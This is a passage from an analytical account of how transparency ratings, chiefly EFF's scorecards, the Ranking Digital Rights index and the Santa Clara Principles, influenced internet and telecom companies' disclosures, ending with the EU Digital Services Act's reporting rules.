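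A simple comparison of rated and unrated companies would underestimate the rating's effect in the regulated industries, because unrated companies there responded too. The comparison of telecom companies after the Snowden disclosures may have the same problem, since an unrated company such as T-Mobile could expect EFF to add it to its ratings, as EFF later did.

### Law schools and the gaming of rankings

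Sharkey and Bromley considered two other ways a company might respond to a rating. It could set up a new department or write a new policy that improved its rating without changing its emissions, or it could misreport its emissions. Either response would be gaming, which means improving the measure without improving what it is supposed to represent.

They thought gaming was unlikely to explain their results, because companies face fines for misreporting and ratings had not improved in a period when emissions stayed high. Between 2001 and 2004, emissions fell among the rated companies in their sample, and the share with good ratings also fell, from 11.5 to 4.7 per cent. KLD added many smaller companies in 2003, so the later figures describe a different group, which weakens this second argument. The fines are a better reason for confidence, although companies still report their own emissions.

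Law schools are the best-known example of organisations changing to suit a ranking. From 2007 the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder published research on how American law schools had responded to the annual rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. They interviewed administrators, employers and alumni. By Sharkey and Bromley's account, the schools at first condemned the rankings, but applicants and employers used them to compare schools, and the schools needed both groups. The schools then turned to activities that would raise their rank, even when the benefit to students was less clear.

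A ranking that counts entrance-test scores, for example, gives a school a reason to offer scholarships to applicants who test well instead of those who need the money. The school then honestly reports higher scores, but it may not teach any better. The evidence for this account comes from people who described what had changed and why, with no comparison group of unranked schools, so it is more useful for explaining how a ranking changes an organisation than for measuring how much.

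The law schools also show that a ranking can be both powerful and harmful. They responded strongly because the ranking had an audience that could punish them. The aid agencies had a less demanding audience and more say over the criteria, and their complaints were milder. Publish What You Fund worked with donors to construct and check its ratings, and technology scorers consult companies in a similar way. Consultation may catch a badly designed criterion early, but it cannot help when scorers can see only a published policy.

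### Conditions for an effect, and whether internet companies met them

Cost mattered in the emissions studies, where companies could make much of the possible improvement cheaply. It also helps explain why law-enforcement guidelines spread in EFF's early editions and the promise to notify users did not. But companies could make costly changes too, since most that held EFF's star for notice kept it under the stricter rule of 2015. They had more than a year to prepare, and that time may matter more than how easy a criterion is to meet.

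Ratings also had more influence on organizations whose leaders saw the subject being rated as part of their profession. Aid agencies had such leaders, but the Department of Defense mostly did not. Among internet companies, small privacy-minded firms like Sonic.net resembled the aid agencies, as did the developers of secure messaging apps who looked to EFF to set standards. The big telecom companies were more like the Department of Defense, because protecting users from government requests was not their purpose.

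An organisation must also be free to make the changes that would improve its rating. Independent aid agencies responded more to ratings than other agencies did. Internet companies were independent in most respects, but the government could forbid them to disclose some information. While the law allowed them to report national security demands only in broad bands, they could not publish exact figures to improve their scores.

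Ratings worked on poorly rated polluters when those companies also faced regulation or strong competition. US internet companies faced little such regulation, because no general law required them to publish transparency reports. They did face competition, as when Verizon and AT&T raced to publish first, and after June 2013 their customers had a new reason to care. Before that added pressure, EFF's requests for figures had led few of the largest companies to publish them.

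Users put less pressure on technology companies than scorers had hoped. Law schools feared losing students and the companies KLD rated feared losing investors, but the people who saw EFF's messaging scorecard could not interpret it, and there is no sign that users left a company because it lacked a star. The aid study suggests that organisations may disclose anyway, to impress their peers. But weak pressure from users makes a change in conduct harder to expect, because someone has to notice when a company's conduct differs from what it publishes.

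Internet companies also had nothing like the Toxics Release Inventory. If a law required them all to report government data requests to a regulator in one format, researchers could compare rated and unrated companies much as Sharkey and Bromley did, and begin to learn whether companies with more stars give the government less data.

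## 2015 to 2025: the Ranking Digital Rights index

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) had no register of companies' conduct to draw on, so its index also rates companies on what they publish. RDR asks for far more than EFF did, and now checks more than 300 details of policy at companies in countries including Mexico and Malaysia. No EFF chart had more than seven columns. Several of the companies RDR rates have named the index as a reason for changes they made, which rarely happened with EFF's charts. It is still hard to tell how much effect the index had, because new privacy laws arrived in the same years and RDR twice made large changes to its questions.

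### From one question to a total score

RDR's 58 indicators fall into three categories: 11 on governance (how a company's leaders oversee its effects on human rights), 24 on freedom of expression, and 23 on privacy. Each indicator consists of several questions, called elements, about what the company discloses. Ranking Digital Rights' *Methods & Standards* sets the score for each element at 100 points for full disclosure, 50 for partial disclosure, and zero for a missing or negative answer. RDR leaves out elements that do not apply to a company and averages the rest.

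The indicator on data breaches has three elements. The table shows the 2022 scores of three telecom companies, calculated from the answers in Ranking Digital Rights' *P15. Data breaches*.

| Does the company clearly disclose... | AT&T | Deutsche Telekom | Vodafone |
|---|---|---|---|
| that it will notify the authorities without undue delay? | Partial: 50 | Yes: 100 | Yes: 100 |
| how it will notify the people affected? | Partial: 50 | Partial: 50 | Yes: 100 |
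| what it will do about the effects on users? | No: 0 | Partial: 50 | Yes: 100 |
| **Score (average)** | **33** | **67** | **100** |

RDR checked three AT&T services (prepaid mobile, postpaid mobile and home broadband) and averaged their scores, but all three had the same answers. A company's total is the average of its indicator scores. If all 58 indicators applied to AT&T, clearly explaining how it would help users after a breach would raise its score on this indicator from 33 to 67 and the company's total by about 0.6 of a point.

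Companies can therefore gain points by rewriting one paragraph at a time, though each rewrite barely changes the total. Every indicator has the same weight, so telling users about government demands, which EFF struggled to get companies to do, counts no more than making the terms of service easy to find.

One team of researchers collects the answers and a second team checks them. RDR's staff settle any differences, compare the answers across companies and send each company its provisional results. The company can object, but only a document made public before RDR's deadline can change its score. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026), AT&T got no credit that year for reporting that it blocks more than two billion spam calls each month, because it had published the figure too late. EFF was more lenient in 2014, when it gave Apple stars for text that Apple had not yet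 published.

### Published policy and actual conduct

The breach indicator measures whether a company has a formal policy in place before a breach, not how well it protects customers' data or whether it warns them of a leak. The guidance for researchers in Ranking Digital Rights' *P15. Data breaches* excludes press releases and blog posts that a company issues after a breach. A company without a formal policy could therefore score zero even if it warned every affected customer within a day.

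A company earns no points for having a legal duty unless it tells the public how it will carry it out. Mexican law requires companies to notify users of a breach that significantly affects their rights, but Ranking Digital Rights (2019) reported that Telcel, América Móvil's Mexican operator, published nothing about this. In France, Orange still scored zero in 2022, four years after European Union law began requiring companies to report serious breaches to a regulator. Orange may have reported every serious breach, but it had published no policy for its customers to consult.

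A company can lose points by being more candid. Google used to say that Android users could control the collection of their location data through a device setting. It then revised the text to say that it might still collect some location data when location history was off, and Ranking Digital Rights' *5. Privacy* (2019) reports that this revision lowered its score. If Google's practice had not changed, the company lost points for describing it more accurately.

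The scores also give little information about how companies behave abroad. RDR reads the parent company's policies and its policies for users in its home market, so MTN's score reflects its South African service, not its services elsewhere in Africa. The telecom companies are consistently less transparent outside their home markets, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026).

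### Results, and changes to the method

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 16 | 31 | Six companies scored at least 50 per cent; the top score was 65 |
| March 2017 | 22 | 35 | More than half of the companies from 2015 had improved |
| April 2018 | 22 | 35 | 17 companies improved |
| May 2019 | 24 | 35 | 19 of the 22 earlier companies improved; few scored above 50 per cent |
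| 2020 | 26 | 58 | Most totals fell because RDR added indicators |
| 2022 | 14 platforms and 12 telecom companies, in separate editions | 58 | Telefónica led the telecom companies with 57 per cent |
| April 2025 | 14 platforms | 58 | No company scored above 50 per cent |
| June 2026 | 12 telecom companies | 58 | The average rose from 29 in 2022 to 34 |

Counting the companies that improved makes progress look broader than it was, because small gains count as much as large ones. Between the 2017 and 2018 editions, Apple and Vodafone disclosed more about how they handle breaches, and five companies, including Tencent and Orange, disclosed more about internal security checks. But Ranking Digital Rights' *4. Security uncertainty* (2018) shows that none improved on how it deals with security flaws that researchers report. A company could also improve in one area and get worse in another. In 2019,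 Facebook explained more clearly how long it kept data but became vaguer about what Instagram collected.

Microsoft came first in 2019, mainly because it had strong governance and applied its policies consistently across its services, according to Ranking Digital Rights (2019). That year Deutsche Telekom became the first telecom company to get the highest privacy score. RDR had only just added it to the index, so its score did not show that telecom companies already in the index had caught up.

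RDR made its largest change of method in 2020, when it added indicators on targeted advertising and on algorithms, such as those that decide which posts a user sees. The total for a company that averaged 60 on the 35 old indicators and 20 on the 23 new ones would fall from 60 to (35 × 60 + 23 × 20) ÷ 58, or about 44, even if its policies had not changed. Google, Microsoft and Facebook were among the companies whose scores fell most, and Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 RDR Index methodology* (2020) attributes the general decline to the new indicators. Etisalat, Axiata and Baidu gained points, although they still disclosed much less than most of the companies whose scores fell.

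RDR grouped new indicators with related old ones and left the old ones intact, so that anyone could still compare results on a single indicator over time (Ranking Digital Rights, 2025). It also rescores earlier disclosures when it finds a mistake or clarifies a rule. This is good practice, but it makes comparisons between published totals misleading. Telefónica scored 57 in both 2022 and 2026, but according to RDR, corrections to the earlier scoring hid a slight decline in its disclosure.

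The breach indicator has had the same three questions since at least 2018, so it offers a fairer comparison over time than the totals. Disclosure spread slowly. Of the ten telecom companies that RDR has rated since 2018, three disclosed something about breaches that year, five in 2022 and eight in 2026. In the 2026 edition of Ranking Digital Rights' *P15. Data breaches*, Axiata rose from zero to 67, while Vodafone, which had the best policy, fell from 100 to 67.

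### The effect of new laws

The EU's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, a month after that year's index came out. Companies had known about it for two years and may have begun to prepare, but it is a less likely explanation for the earlier improvements than for the later ones.

Nearly every company in the 2019 edition had updated its privacy policy during 2018. Of the 22 companies RDR had rated the year before, 13 improved their disclosure of how they handle users' information. Seven companies explained more clearly why they collect and share data, six explained how users could obtain their own data, and six said more about how long they keep it. The regulation requires companies to tell people all these things. RDR concluded that regulatory demands appeared to have led to many of the improvements. Chinese rules that also took effect in May 2018 may explain why Baidu and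 Tencent improved.

Comparing European companies with the rest would not isolate the effect of the EU regulation, which also influenced policies outside Europe. Facebook was among the companies that improved, even though RDR had read its policy for American users, whom the regulation mostly did not protect. A global company may find it simpler to rewrite one policy for everyone.

The law did not make companies disclose everything that RDR wanted. Half of the 12 telecom companies earned no points in 2019 for disclosing how long they keep data, and the highest-scoring platforms, Facebook and Twitter, earned only 40 per cent. Deutsche Telekom was the only company in the index to state that it turned targeted advertising off by default. Most telecom companies disclosed little or nothing about how they responded to government demands for data, and the new privacy rules did little to change that.

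A later EU law on sustainability reporting may have had a similar effect on the telecom results of 2026. It requires large companies to report on matters such as board oversight and risk management. Axiata, Bharti Airtel, Ooredoo and e& (formerly Etisalat) each gained at least ten points on governance. Ranking Digital Rights suggested the law as a possible cause because the largest improvements came in the areas the law emphasises. None of the four companies is based in Europe, but multinationals around the world had used the law as a benchmark.

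### Companies that credited the index

Transparency reports on government demands are better evidence of RDR's influence, because neither EU law required them. MTN, a South African company that operates in many African countries, published its first report in time for the 2020 index and cited RDR as a key source of reporting standards. América Móvil also called RDR a major inspiration for its first report. MTN's total score rose from 23 in 2020 to 34 in 2022 and 42 in 2026, and América Móvil's rose from 22 to 32 to 41 over the same years.

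Ranking Digital Rights describes the two reports as the first by companies in Africa and Latin America. This overstates América Móvil's case, because its Chilean branch, Claro, had published reports since 2018. Headquarters could therefore have learned from Claro as well as from RDR. MTN's case doesn't have this complication, and MTN cited RDR in the report itself, where other readers could check it.

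In its 2019 report card on Telefónica, RDR made three recommendations, on security, handling of user information and transparency reporting. The company carried out all three by the next edition. Carlo Manuel Drauth, who is responsible for human rights there, told RDR that "it always helps if you have an internationally accepted benchmark" when making the case for change internally. He also said RDR's indicators provided a blueprint for Telefónica's online transparency centre. The index had given sympathetic employees an argument to use with their superiors, as RDR's theory predicted.

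América Móvil described a similar effect of competition, saying that seeing a rival's score jump helped its staff push for changes. Ncumisa Willie, who manages digital human rights at MTN, said that seeing the company's own score improve made people want to do more.

RDR chose these three companies because their scores had risen, and it did the interviews itself. It published no matching interviews with companies that had ignored it, so readers cannot tell whether those companies also had a sympathetic employee who could use a good benchmark. The outside evaluator interviewed a broader group in 2018, but those results also come from RDR's own account of its impact.

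Ooredoo and Etisalat had long scored badly, and RDR had criticised them for years. Publishing a privacy policy was about the easiest improvement available to them, but it took them several editions to do it. Both published one between the 2019 and 2020 editions.

### Letters, investors and laws

After several editions of the index, Access Now has written to the rated companies to ask for particular improvements. Some have replied, which shows that someone at the company has looked at its results, but a reply may only defend the existing policy. The letters also make it harder to isolate RDR's influence, since a company that later changes has heard from both organisations.

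Investors have used the index too. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) reports that the fund companies Domini and Calvert drew on it in investment decisions, 49 investors signed a statement welcoming it, and Arjuna Capital cited RDR's research in a shareholder resolution. RDR also lists 13 international campaigns that drew on its data. Companies plausibly felt pressure from shareholders as a result, but RDR does not trace a particular policy change to any of these actions or campaigns.

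Its example from lawmaking is a bill introduced in the New York City Council in September 2018. The bill would have stopped cable companies from refusing service to customers who did not consent to the collection of their personal information. A New School study of local internet providers, which used a method adapted from RDR's, helped inform the bill. RDR claims credit only for contributing to the bill's introduction, and does not say that it passed.

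Local researchers have used RDR's method in Pakistan, Kenya, Senegal, the Arab states and elsewhere, and RDR counts more than 200 companies rated in 46 countries. Some groups found that the indicators suited small companies poorly. For example, a firm that is not on a stock exchange may have no board of directors, and so cannot earn credit for board oversight.

A few of these local groups returned to see whether companies had changed. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network used RDR's method to study 13 telecom operators in six countries in 2022, then checked Albania again in early 2024. Two Albanian operators had merged by then. The merged company disclosed slightly more about what user data it shared and why, but neither it nor Vodafone Albania published anything about how it handled government demands to restrict content. This is discouraging, but the follow-up came less than a year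 after the first results were published, which is too early to judge the method.

The evidence that the index influenced companies is more direct than any available for EFF's charts, because people inside companies describe what they did and why. But nearly all of it reaches the public through RDR, which has donors to persuade. The evidence strongly suggests that the index helped a few willing companies publish more, but is much weaker support for crediting the index when 17 or 19 companies improved at a time.

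### The 2025 edition

RDR rated the big platforms again in April 2025, after a three-year gap. Most had improved slightly and only two scored lower, but RDR judged that the group as a whole was stagnating. Microsoft ranked first with 50 per cent, the same score as in 2022. Two companies had stopped publishing data on how they enforced their advertising rules. TikTok, new to the index, led on freedom of expression because of its strong transparency reporting. Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025) also reported small improvements at some companies but worrying inertia overall.

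X, formerly Twitter, had the steepest decline of any company in the history of the index. It had long ranked first, but in 2025 it came seventh. RDR had last rated it just before Elon Musk bought it in 2022. Its disclosures about governance declined the most. RDR had kept the same indicators, so a change of method does not explain the decline.

A new owner can replace both the employees who want better disclosure and the superiors who listen to them. Musk also took Twitter private, which removed the ordinary shareholders who might have asked about its score. RDR found that the only two private companies it rated, X and TikTok's owner ByteDance, both lagged on governance. Two companies are too few to show that private ownership was the cause, but the result is what we would expect if some of the pressure on the other companies came from investors.

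Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent improved the most. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) attributes their gains to a regulatory crackdown by the Chinese government and pressure from international investors, rather than to the index itself. All three companies still disclosed nothing about the government's demands for user data or content removal. A regulator can push companies to disclose how their boards work while preferring that they not disclose its own requests.

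Nine of the 12 telecom companies improved in the 2026 results, and Orange gained nearly nine points, largely by publishing rules on advertising. But Telefónica, Vodafone and AT&T, the leaders in 2022, all disclosed less than before. RDR wrote that they might have hit a ceiling. This differs from the ceiling effect that forced EFF to find harder criteria, because even Telefónica had more than 40 points left to gain.

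Part of Vodafone's decline came from leaving the Global Network Initiative, a body in which companies, investors and advocates agree on human rights principles and outside assessors review how members apply them. Vodafone pledged to keep following the principles, but Ranking Digital Rights' *Telecommunications companies* (2026) reports that leaving weakened its disclosure of how it assesses the risks of government laws, a subject the initiative's reviews had covered. The initiative had therefore contributed to Vodafone's earlier score. MTN also left, even as it rose to second place.

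Network shutdowns and government censorship had first drawn campaigners to telecom companies, but RDR judged the industry less transparent about these subjects than it had been four years earlier. Only AT&T, MTN and Telefónica published any figures on government orders to block websites or restrict accounts. Companies had improved most in describing their internal oversight, which they could do without revealing anything about a government.

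### Keeping an index going

Rebecca MacKinnon founded RDR in 2013 and spent more than two years developing the method, with help from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, before the first edition. The project then grew at New America. By 2020 it had more than a dozen staff, and 32 outside researchers from 17 countries also worked on that year's edition. Foundations such as the MacArthur Foundation paid for the work. RDR takes no money from companies, which protects its independence but leaves it reliant on a few funders.

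RDR split the index in 2022, partly because rating 26 companies every year had strained its resources and readers had found the results too dense to take in at once. In January 2024 the project moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a larger organization that rates 2,000 companies, but the index did not return to a yearly schedule. Platforms waited three years for their next scores, and telecom companies four.

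Such gaps matter because the method relies on repeated comparison. X's retreat began after the 2022 edition, and RDR did not publish a new score until the company had been under its new owner for more than two years. An annual edition would have shown rivals and investors the decline as it happened, though it might not have changed Musk's mind. Long gaps also make causes harder to separate, because more laws and changes of ownership fall between scores.

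In April 2026 RDR announced that it was independent again, with the nonprofit Superbloom Design handling its finances and another organisation helping to lead the research. It said that funding cuts since early 2025 had severely weakened or closed many similar groups, and that the survivors were under pressure to lower their standards or accept corporate money. It planned to investigate more kinds of company, including makers of generative AI, in short joint projects with other groups. Later that year it received an unexpected award from a lawsuit over a data breach, which it called a breakthrough donation in its *News*. RDR probably can't rely on a similar award to fund the next edition.

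## 2018 onwards: the Santa Clara Principles, from endorsement to law

EFF's earlier charts had mostly covered governments' demands for users' data. Platforms also delete posts and suspend accounts under their own rules, and in early 2018 they published very little about these decisions. That February, advocates and academics at a conference in Santa Clara, California, began drafting a standard. EFF, three other advocacy groups and four academics released it in May as the Santa Clara Principles. EFF said that platforms under pressure to police hate speech had too often deleted legitimate posts. About a year later, EFF made support for the Principles a criterion on its scorecard, and by the end of 2022 the European Union had written similar duties into law.

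### Numbers, notice and appeal

Under the first Santa Clara Principle, a company should publish how many posts and accounts were flagged by people or software as breaking its rules, and how many it removed or suspended. It should break these figures down by the rule broken, the type of content, the source of the flag and the location of the people involved. The coalition wanted companies to publish the data in a machine-readable format, every quarter if possible.

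The second principle is notice. A company that removes a post or suspends an account should tell the user which content broke which clause of the rules, how the company found the content and how to appeal. If a government flagged the post, the notice should say so unless the law forbids it.

Under the third principle, appeal, someone who took no part in the original decision should review it, the user should be able to add information, and the company should explain the result. The coalition mentioned review by an outside body only as a long-term possibility.

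Suppose a platform deletes a journalist's photograph of a wounded protester. Under the Principles, the platform would tell the journalist that it had applied its rule on graphic violence after a government complained, and the journalist could explain the picture's news value to a new reviewer. The platform would also include the deletion in its next published figures, categorized by the rule applied and the source of the complaint.

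A company can meet the first principle just by publishing information, but the other two depend on what it does each time it penalises a user.

### EFF's scorecards of 2018 and 2019

At the end of May 2018 EFF published a "censorship edition" of "Who Has Your Back", which replaced all its old criteria with five new ones. Two rewarded platforms for reporting governments' requests to remove content, one for requests based on local law and the other for those based on the platform's own rules. The remaining three covered notice, appeals, and limiting a legally ordered removal to the country that ordered it. Apple's App Store, the Google Play store and YouTube earned all five stars. Medium, Reddit and WordPress.com missed only the star for notice, which EFF found was the hardest to earn.

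The June 2019 edition again covered 16 platforms. EFF dropped the star for geographic limits and added two, for publishing the number of appeals and for publicly supporting the Santa Clara Principles. Only Reddit earned all six stars. Apple's App Store and the code-sharing site GitHub earned five each. The table uses that edition's company reports to count the other five stars separately for platforms that supported the Principles and those that did not.

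| Practice that EFF rated in 2019 | Endorsed the Principles (12 platforms) | Did not endorse (4 platforms) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports government requests based on law | 8 | 2 |
| Reports government requests based on the platform's rules | 7 | 2 |
| Promises notice of every removal and suspension | 4 | 0 |
| Lets users appeal every removal and suspension | 9 | 2 |
| Publishes the number of appeals | 1 | 0 |

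Only Apple's App Store, Facebook, GitHub and Reddit promised notice. Several other platforms let users appeal but didn't promise to tell them about the decisions they could appeal. EFF pointed out that this made the right to appeal much less useful.

Volume may explain part of the difference. GitHub received nine government takedown requests in 2018, all from Russia. Reddit relies on volunteer moderators to run its forums, and an app store deals with developers who have a business reason to read its rules. EFF acknowledged that comprehensive notice takes a large and unpredictable amount of resources. Facebook still made the promise, despite being a very large platform.

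In May 2018, Facebook promised to notify users only when it removed their posts for nudity, hate speech or graphic violence. By June 2019, it promised notice for violations of any of its rules. It also extended appeals to what it called the "vast majority" of violations, but EFF withheld the star for appeals because Facebook did not say exactly which violations it excluded.

The scorecard was only one of the pressures on Facebook. In April 2018, before the Principles existed, the company announced that it would expand appeals. Later that year a coalition that included several of the Principles' authors wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, asking for appeals under every rule. EFF's *Santa Clara Principles Open Consultation Report* (2021), written with a dozen other groups, credits that letter with part of the expansion.

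Google Play and YouTube lost the star for notice in 2019, mainly because EFF now looked for a promise to tell users about removals that a government requested under local law. The drop in their scores therefore reflects a closer reading and a stricter rule, and is not evidence that they told users less than before.

EFF's stars were also an imperfect measure of the Principles. The first principle covers every post a company removes under its rules, but EFF's two reporting stars covered only government requests, so a platform could earn both without revealing how many posts it deleted on its own initiative. Facebook earned neither star, even though it partly met the principle by publishing figures on nine kinds of rule violation.

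### When and how companies endorsed the Principles

A company could earn the star for supporting the Principles without following them. EFF described the star as a sign of commitment to better practice in future. Twelve platforms earned it with ten statements, because Google's statement covered both Google Play and YouTube, and Facebook's also covered Instagram.

When EFF launched the Principles in May 2018, well before any of the statements that can be dated, it said that future projects would use them as a benchmark. The page EFF links to for GitHub's statement dates from 23 January 2019, and the one for LinkedIn's probably from 18 April 2019, two months before the new scorecard. Reddit and Snap included their statements in their transparency reports. Tumblr had not published its statement when the scorecard appeared, but had given EFF the text and promised to post it within weeks.

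Tumblr's timing is the clearest sign that the star prompted an endorsement, because the company sent its statement to EFF before showing it to users. EFF also relaxed its 2019 criteria, which count only public statements, to give Tumblr credit. GitHub's statement is weaker evidence because it appeared five months before the scorecard, in a report that the company might have written the same way without a scorecard.

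The wording also suggests a common source. Nine of the ten statements support the "spirit" of the Principles. Apple, Medium and Reddit each add that they see the Principles as "a starting point" for further discussion. Companies may have copied one another or worked from language they knew EFF would accept, as they seem to have done with their 2014 promises to notify users.

The consultation report says that EFF's 2019 scorecard obtained the twelve endorsements. EFF helped write that report, but the dates and the wording make the claim plausible, and no law required a company to say anything about the Principles. The scorecard probably caused most of the endorsements, though endorsing the Principles was among the easiest steps that any of EFF's charts had rewarded.

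### From endorsement to practice

In 2019, a platform's endorsement of the Principles was a poor guide to its practices. Only three of the twelve endorsers, Apple's App Store, GitHub and Reddit, earned stars for both notice and appeals. Snap endorsed the Principles, although EFF found neither an appeals policy nor a general promise to notify users. Instagram's only star was for its endorsement. Pinterest and WordPress.com did not endorse the Principles, but each earned stars for letting users appeal and for reporting government requests in enough detail, and so did better than Facebook, LinkedIn or Tumblr.

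Some endorsers connected the Principles with changes they were making. Reddit wrote that the additional figures in its transparency report helped "bring Reddit into line" with the Principles. GitHub said it was working to align its practices with them as far as possible. Like MTN's later acknowledgement of Ranking Digital Rights, these statements are public and describe particular reports. Reddit's statement is the best evidence that the Principles influenced what a company disclosed, though Reddit had already earned four of five stars in 2018 and was evidently willing to disclose.

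The coalition's own consultation report found that only Reddit had implemented the 2018 text in full and that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube fell well short. This may overstate Reddit's compliance. The report refers readers to EFF's scorecard, which did not test several of the Principles' details, such as whether a different person reviewed each appeal or whether a notice explained how the company had found the post.

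The coalition also overstated what companies had promised. The Santa Clara Principles' *Toolkit for Social Media Companies* says that the twelve platforms had committed to adhering to the Principles, and then criticises most of them for failing to follow through. The companies had only supported the spirit of the Principles, which is a much weaker commitment. They had chosen wording that would earn EFF's star while leaving them free to decide how far to go, and EFF had accepted it.

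In 2023 two researchers outside the coalition, Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh, compared platforms' transparency reports with the Principles and also found large gaps. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) summarises their results: companies disclosed government requests and their own removals unevenly, gave totals with little explanation of how they had counted, and differed widely in what they covered. The voluntary Principles had told companies what to count, but companies still did not count it in the same way. The same problem had made their reports on government data requests hard to compare.

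### The 2021 revision

The coalition released a second version of the Principles on 8 December 2021. The first had come from a small group, and allies elsewhere complained that it missed problems in countries outside the United States and Western Europe, where platforms often spent less on moderation and appeals. Platforms had begun to demote posts as well as delete them. During the pandemic, many sent their moderators home and relied more on software, and some announced that they would suspend appeals altogether.

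The coalition invited comments and received nearly 30 detailed submissions from about 18 countries. The most consistent request was for moderators who understand the language and culture of the people whose posts they judge. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights, for instance, wanted to know how long the moderators responsible for a language had lived in the area. Facebook also commented, arguing that companies should explain how they hire and train reviewers because this would reveal more than a statistic on how many are proficient in a language.

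New America's *The Santa Clara Principles 2.0* (2021) explains that the revised text has two parts. The foundational principles apply to every company and deal with matters such as human rights, clear rules and cultural understanding. The more detailed operational principles are mainly for the largest and most mature companies. Both parts cover advertising as well as ordinary posts, and they apply to any penalty a company imposes under its rules, including making a post harder to find. The coalition considered adding recommendation systems but decided that requiring companies to give notice of such frequent decisions would be unworkable.

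The first endorsements had achieved little, so the coalition asked for more this time. It asked each company to publish a plan for carrying out each principle, with target dates and the resources set aside, and to report on its progress every six months. A company that thought it was too small or too new to meet a principle should explain why and estimate when it would be ready. A scorer could check such a plan a year later, which is impossible with a statement of support for the spirit of the principles.

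Ranking Digital Rights, EFF and New America helped write the revised principles. The same organisations also scored companies against similar criteria and judged whether the scores had worked.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022. It regulates online services in layers, with the most duties for "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Husovec (2024), in *Principles of the Digital Services Act*, sets out the procedure that a platform must follow when someone reports a post as illegal:

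1. The platform must offer an easy electronic way to report the post (Article 16).
2. If it removes or restricts the post, it must give the user a statement of reasons (Article 17).
3. The user can appeal within the company (Article 20).
4. The user can then take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts (Article 21).

Users also have the last three protections when a platform removes a post for breaking its own rules. The table compares the act with the 2018 Principles.

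| | Santa Clara Principles, 2018 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The content, the clause it broke, how the company found it and how to appeal | A clear and specific statement of reasons, with the law or rule applied and ways to appeal |
| Appeal | Review by someone new to the case | An internal appeal, then an independent body |
| Figures | Ideally every quarter | At least once a year, or every six months for very large platforms |
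| Record of individual decisions | None | A public database, without users' names |
| If a company fails | Criticism | Fines of up to 6 per cent of global revenue |

The Principles and the act are strikingly similar, but this does not prove that the Principles shaped the act, because both follow an older legal tradition. Courts and public authorities have long had to tell people the case against them, give reasons and allow an appeal, and Husovec describes the act as drawing on constitutional and administrative law. On this point Husovec cites a 2019 book by Nicolas Suzor, who had helped to write the Principles. The citation links the Principles to later scholarship on the act, but it does not show that the people who drafted the law relied on them.

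The EU also had its own precedents. Husovec traces the act's "trusted flaggers", expert groups whose reports a platform must handle first, to European Commission documents of 2017 and 2018 and to existing industry practice. According to the Wikipedia article *Digital Services Act*, the act builds largely on the 2018 document, a recommendation issued on 1 March, two months before the Principles. But Husovec found few procedural safeguards in either document, so the act's rules for notice and appeal may also have had other influences. The European Parliament had also asked for clear reporting duties before the Commission proposed the act in 2020.

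The revised Principles appeared a year after the Commission's proposal, so they could have influenced only later changes to it. The 2018 version came early enough to have contributed to the proposal, and people working on internet law knew several of its authors' organisations well. But the evidence for its influence is its timing and its resemblance to the proposal, which is weaker than the evidence Reddit's statement or Tumblr's unpublished text provides for the scorecard's influence.

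In the Santa Clara Principles' *A Note to Regulators*, the coalition warned governments not to use the Principles as a template for regulation, and gave four reasons. Small companies might lack the resources to meet duties written for large ones, which would discourage competition. Governments might use the rules as cover for restricting speech. Countries differ in their laws and cultures, and online services change so quickly that a law might soon be out of date.

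The act partly meets the first of these objections, because its duties increase with a service's size and role. The last objection applies more strongly, since amending an EU regulation takes years. The coalition was open to some regulation. It asked governments to consider legal as well as voluntary ways to encourage transparency, to stop forbidding companies to disclose official demands, and to publish figures on their own removal requests.

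### What platforms publish under the law

The largest platforms began publishing reports under the act in autumn 2023, and since 17 February 2024 the reporting duty has covered online intermediaries generally. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, a company must state how many orders it received from authorities, how much content it took down and how often its automated moderation makes mistakes. Very large platforms must also describe their moderators' qualifications and languages. Neither the 2018 Principles nor the criteria for EFF's stars had included error rates.

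The law also covers companies that scorecards had failed to change or had never rated. In 2018 EFF tried to contact the French video site Dailymotion through its website, Twitter and LinkedIn, and received no reply. Dailymotion had no transparency report in either the 2018 or 2019 edition of EFF's scorecard, and earned no stars in 2019. A regulator can impose a fine, which EFF could not do. The Commission's list of reporting companies includes the shopping sites Shein and Temu, the travel site Booking.com and several pornography sites, none of which appeared on EFF's charts.

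Since September 2023 the Commission has also run the public database of platforms' statements of reasons. Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million entries from eight social media platforms for the second half of 2025.

The number of entries has not guaranteed their quality. Early studies of the database found that platforms often cited a breach of their terms of service without specifying which provision the user had broken, a detail the Principles had asked for in 2018. Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports, but their database entries described decisions that were not fully automated. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, also identified inconsistent data as a weakness of the system.

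The Commission responded with a common template, which took effect in July 2025. The first reports to use it came out in February 2026 in a machine-readable format, which the coalition had requested nearly eight years earlier. Trujillo and colleagues checked the eight platforms' reports and found problems with all of them. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

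The act requires platforms to send their decisions to the database "without undue delay", but their speed also varied greatly. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually sent theirs on the same day. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 30.9 days, the longest of the eight platforms.

Under Elon Musk, X could abandon the voluntary promise it had made as Twitter with few consequences, but it continued to publish what the law required, even if the data arrived late. Twitter had endorsed the Principles in 2019 and said it was committed to sharing more detail about how it enforced its rules. Its score on the Ranking Digital Rights index fell sharply under Musk, yet the Commission lists seven reports from X under the act, from November 2023 to August 2026.

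By 2025, two platforms had also stopped publishing their voluntary figures on advertising enforcement. There is no sign that the act caused any of these cuts, and it might even increase disclosure elsewhere. *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), by the US technology think tank ITIF, argues that companies facing different national rules often follow the strictest everywhere. But a company that does so may also decide it needs to publish only what the law requires.

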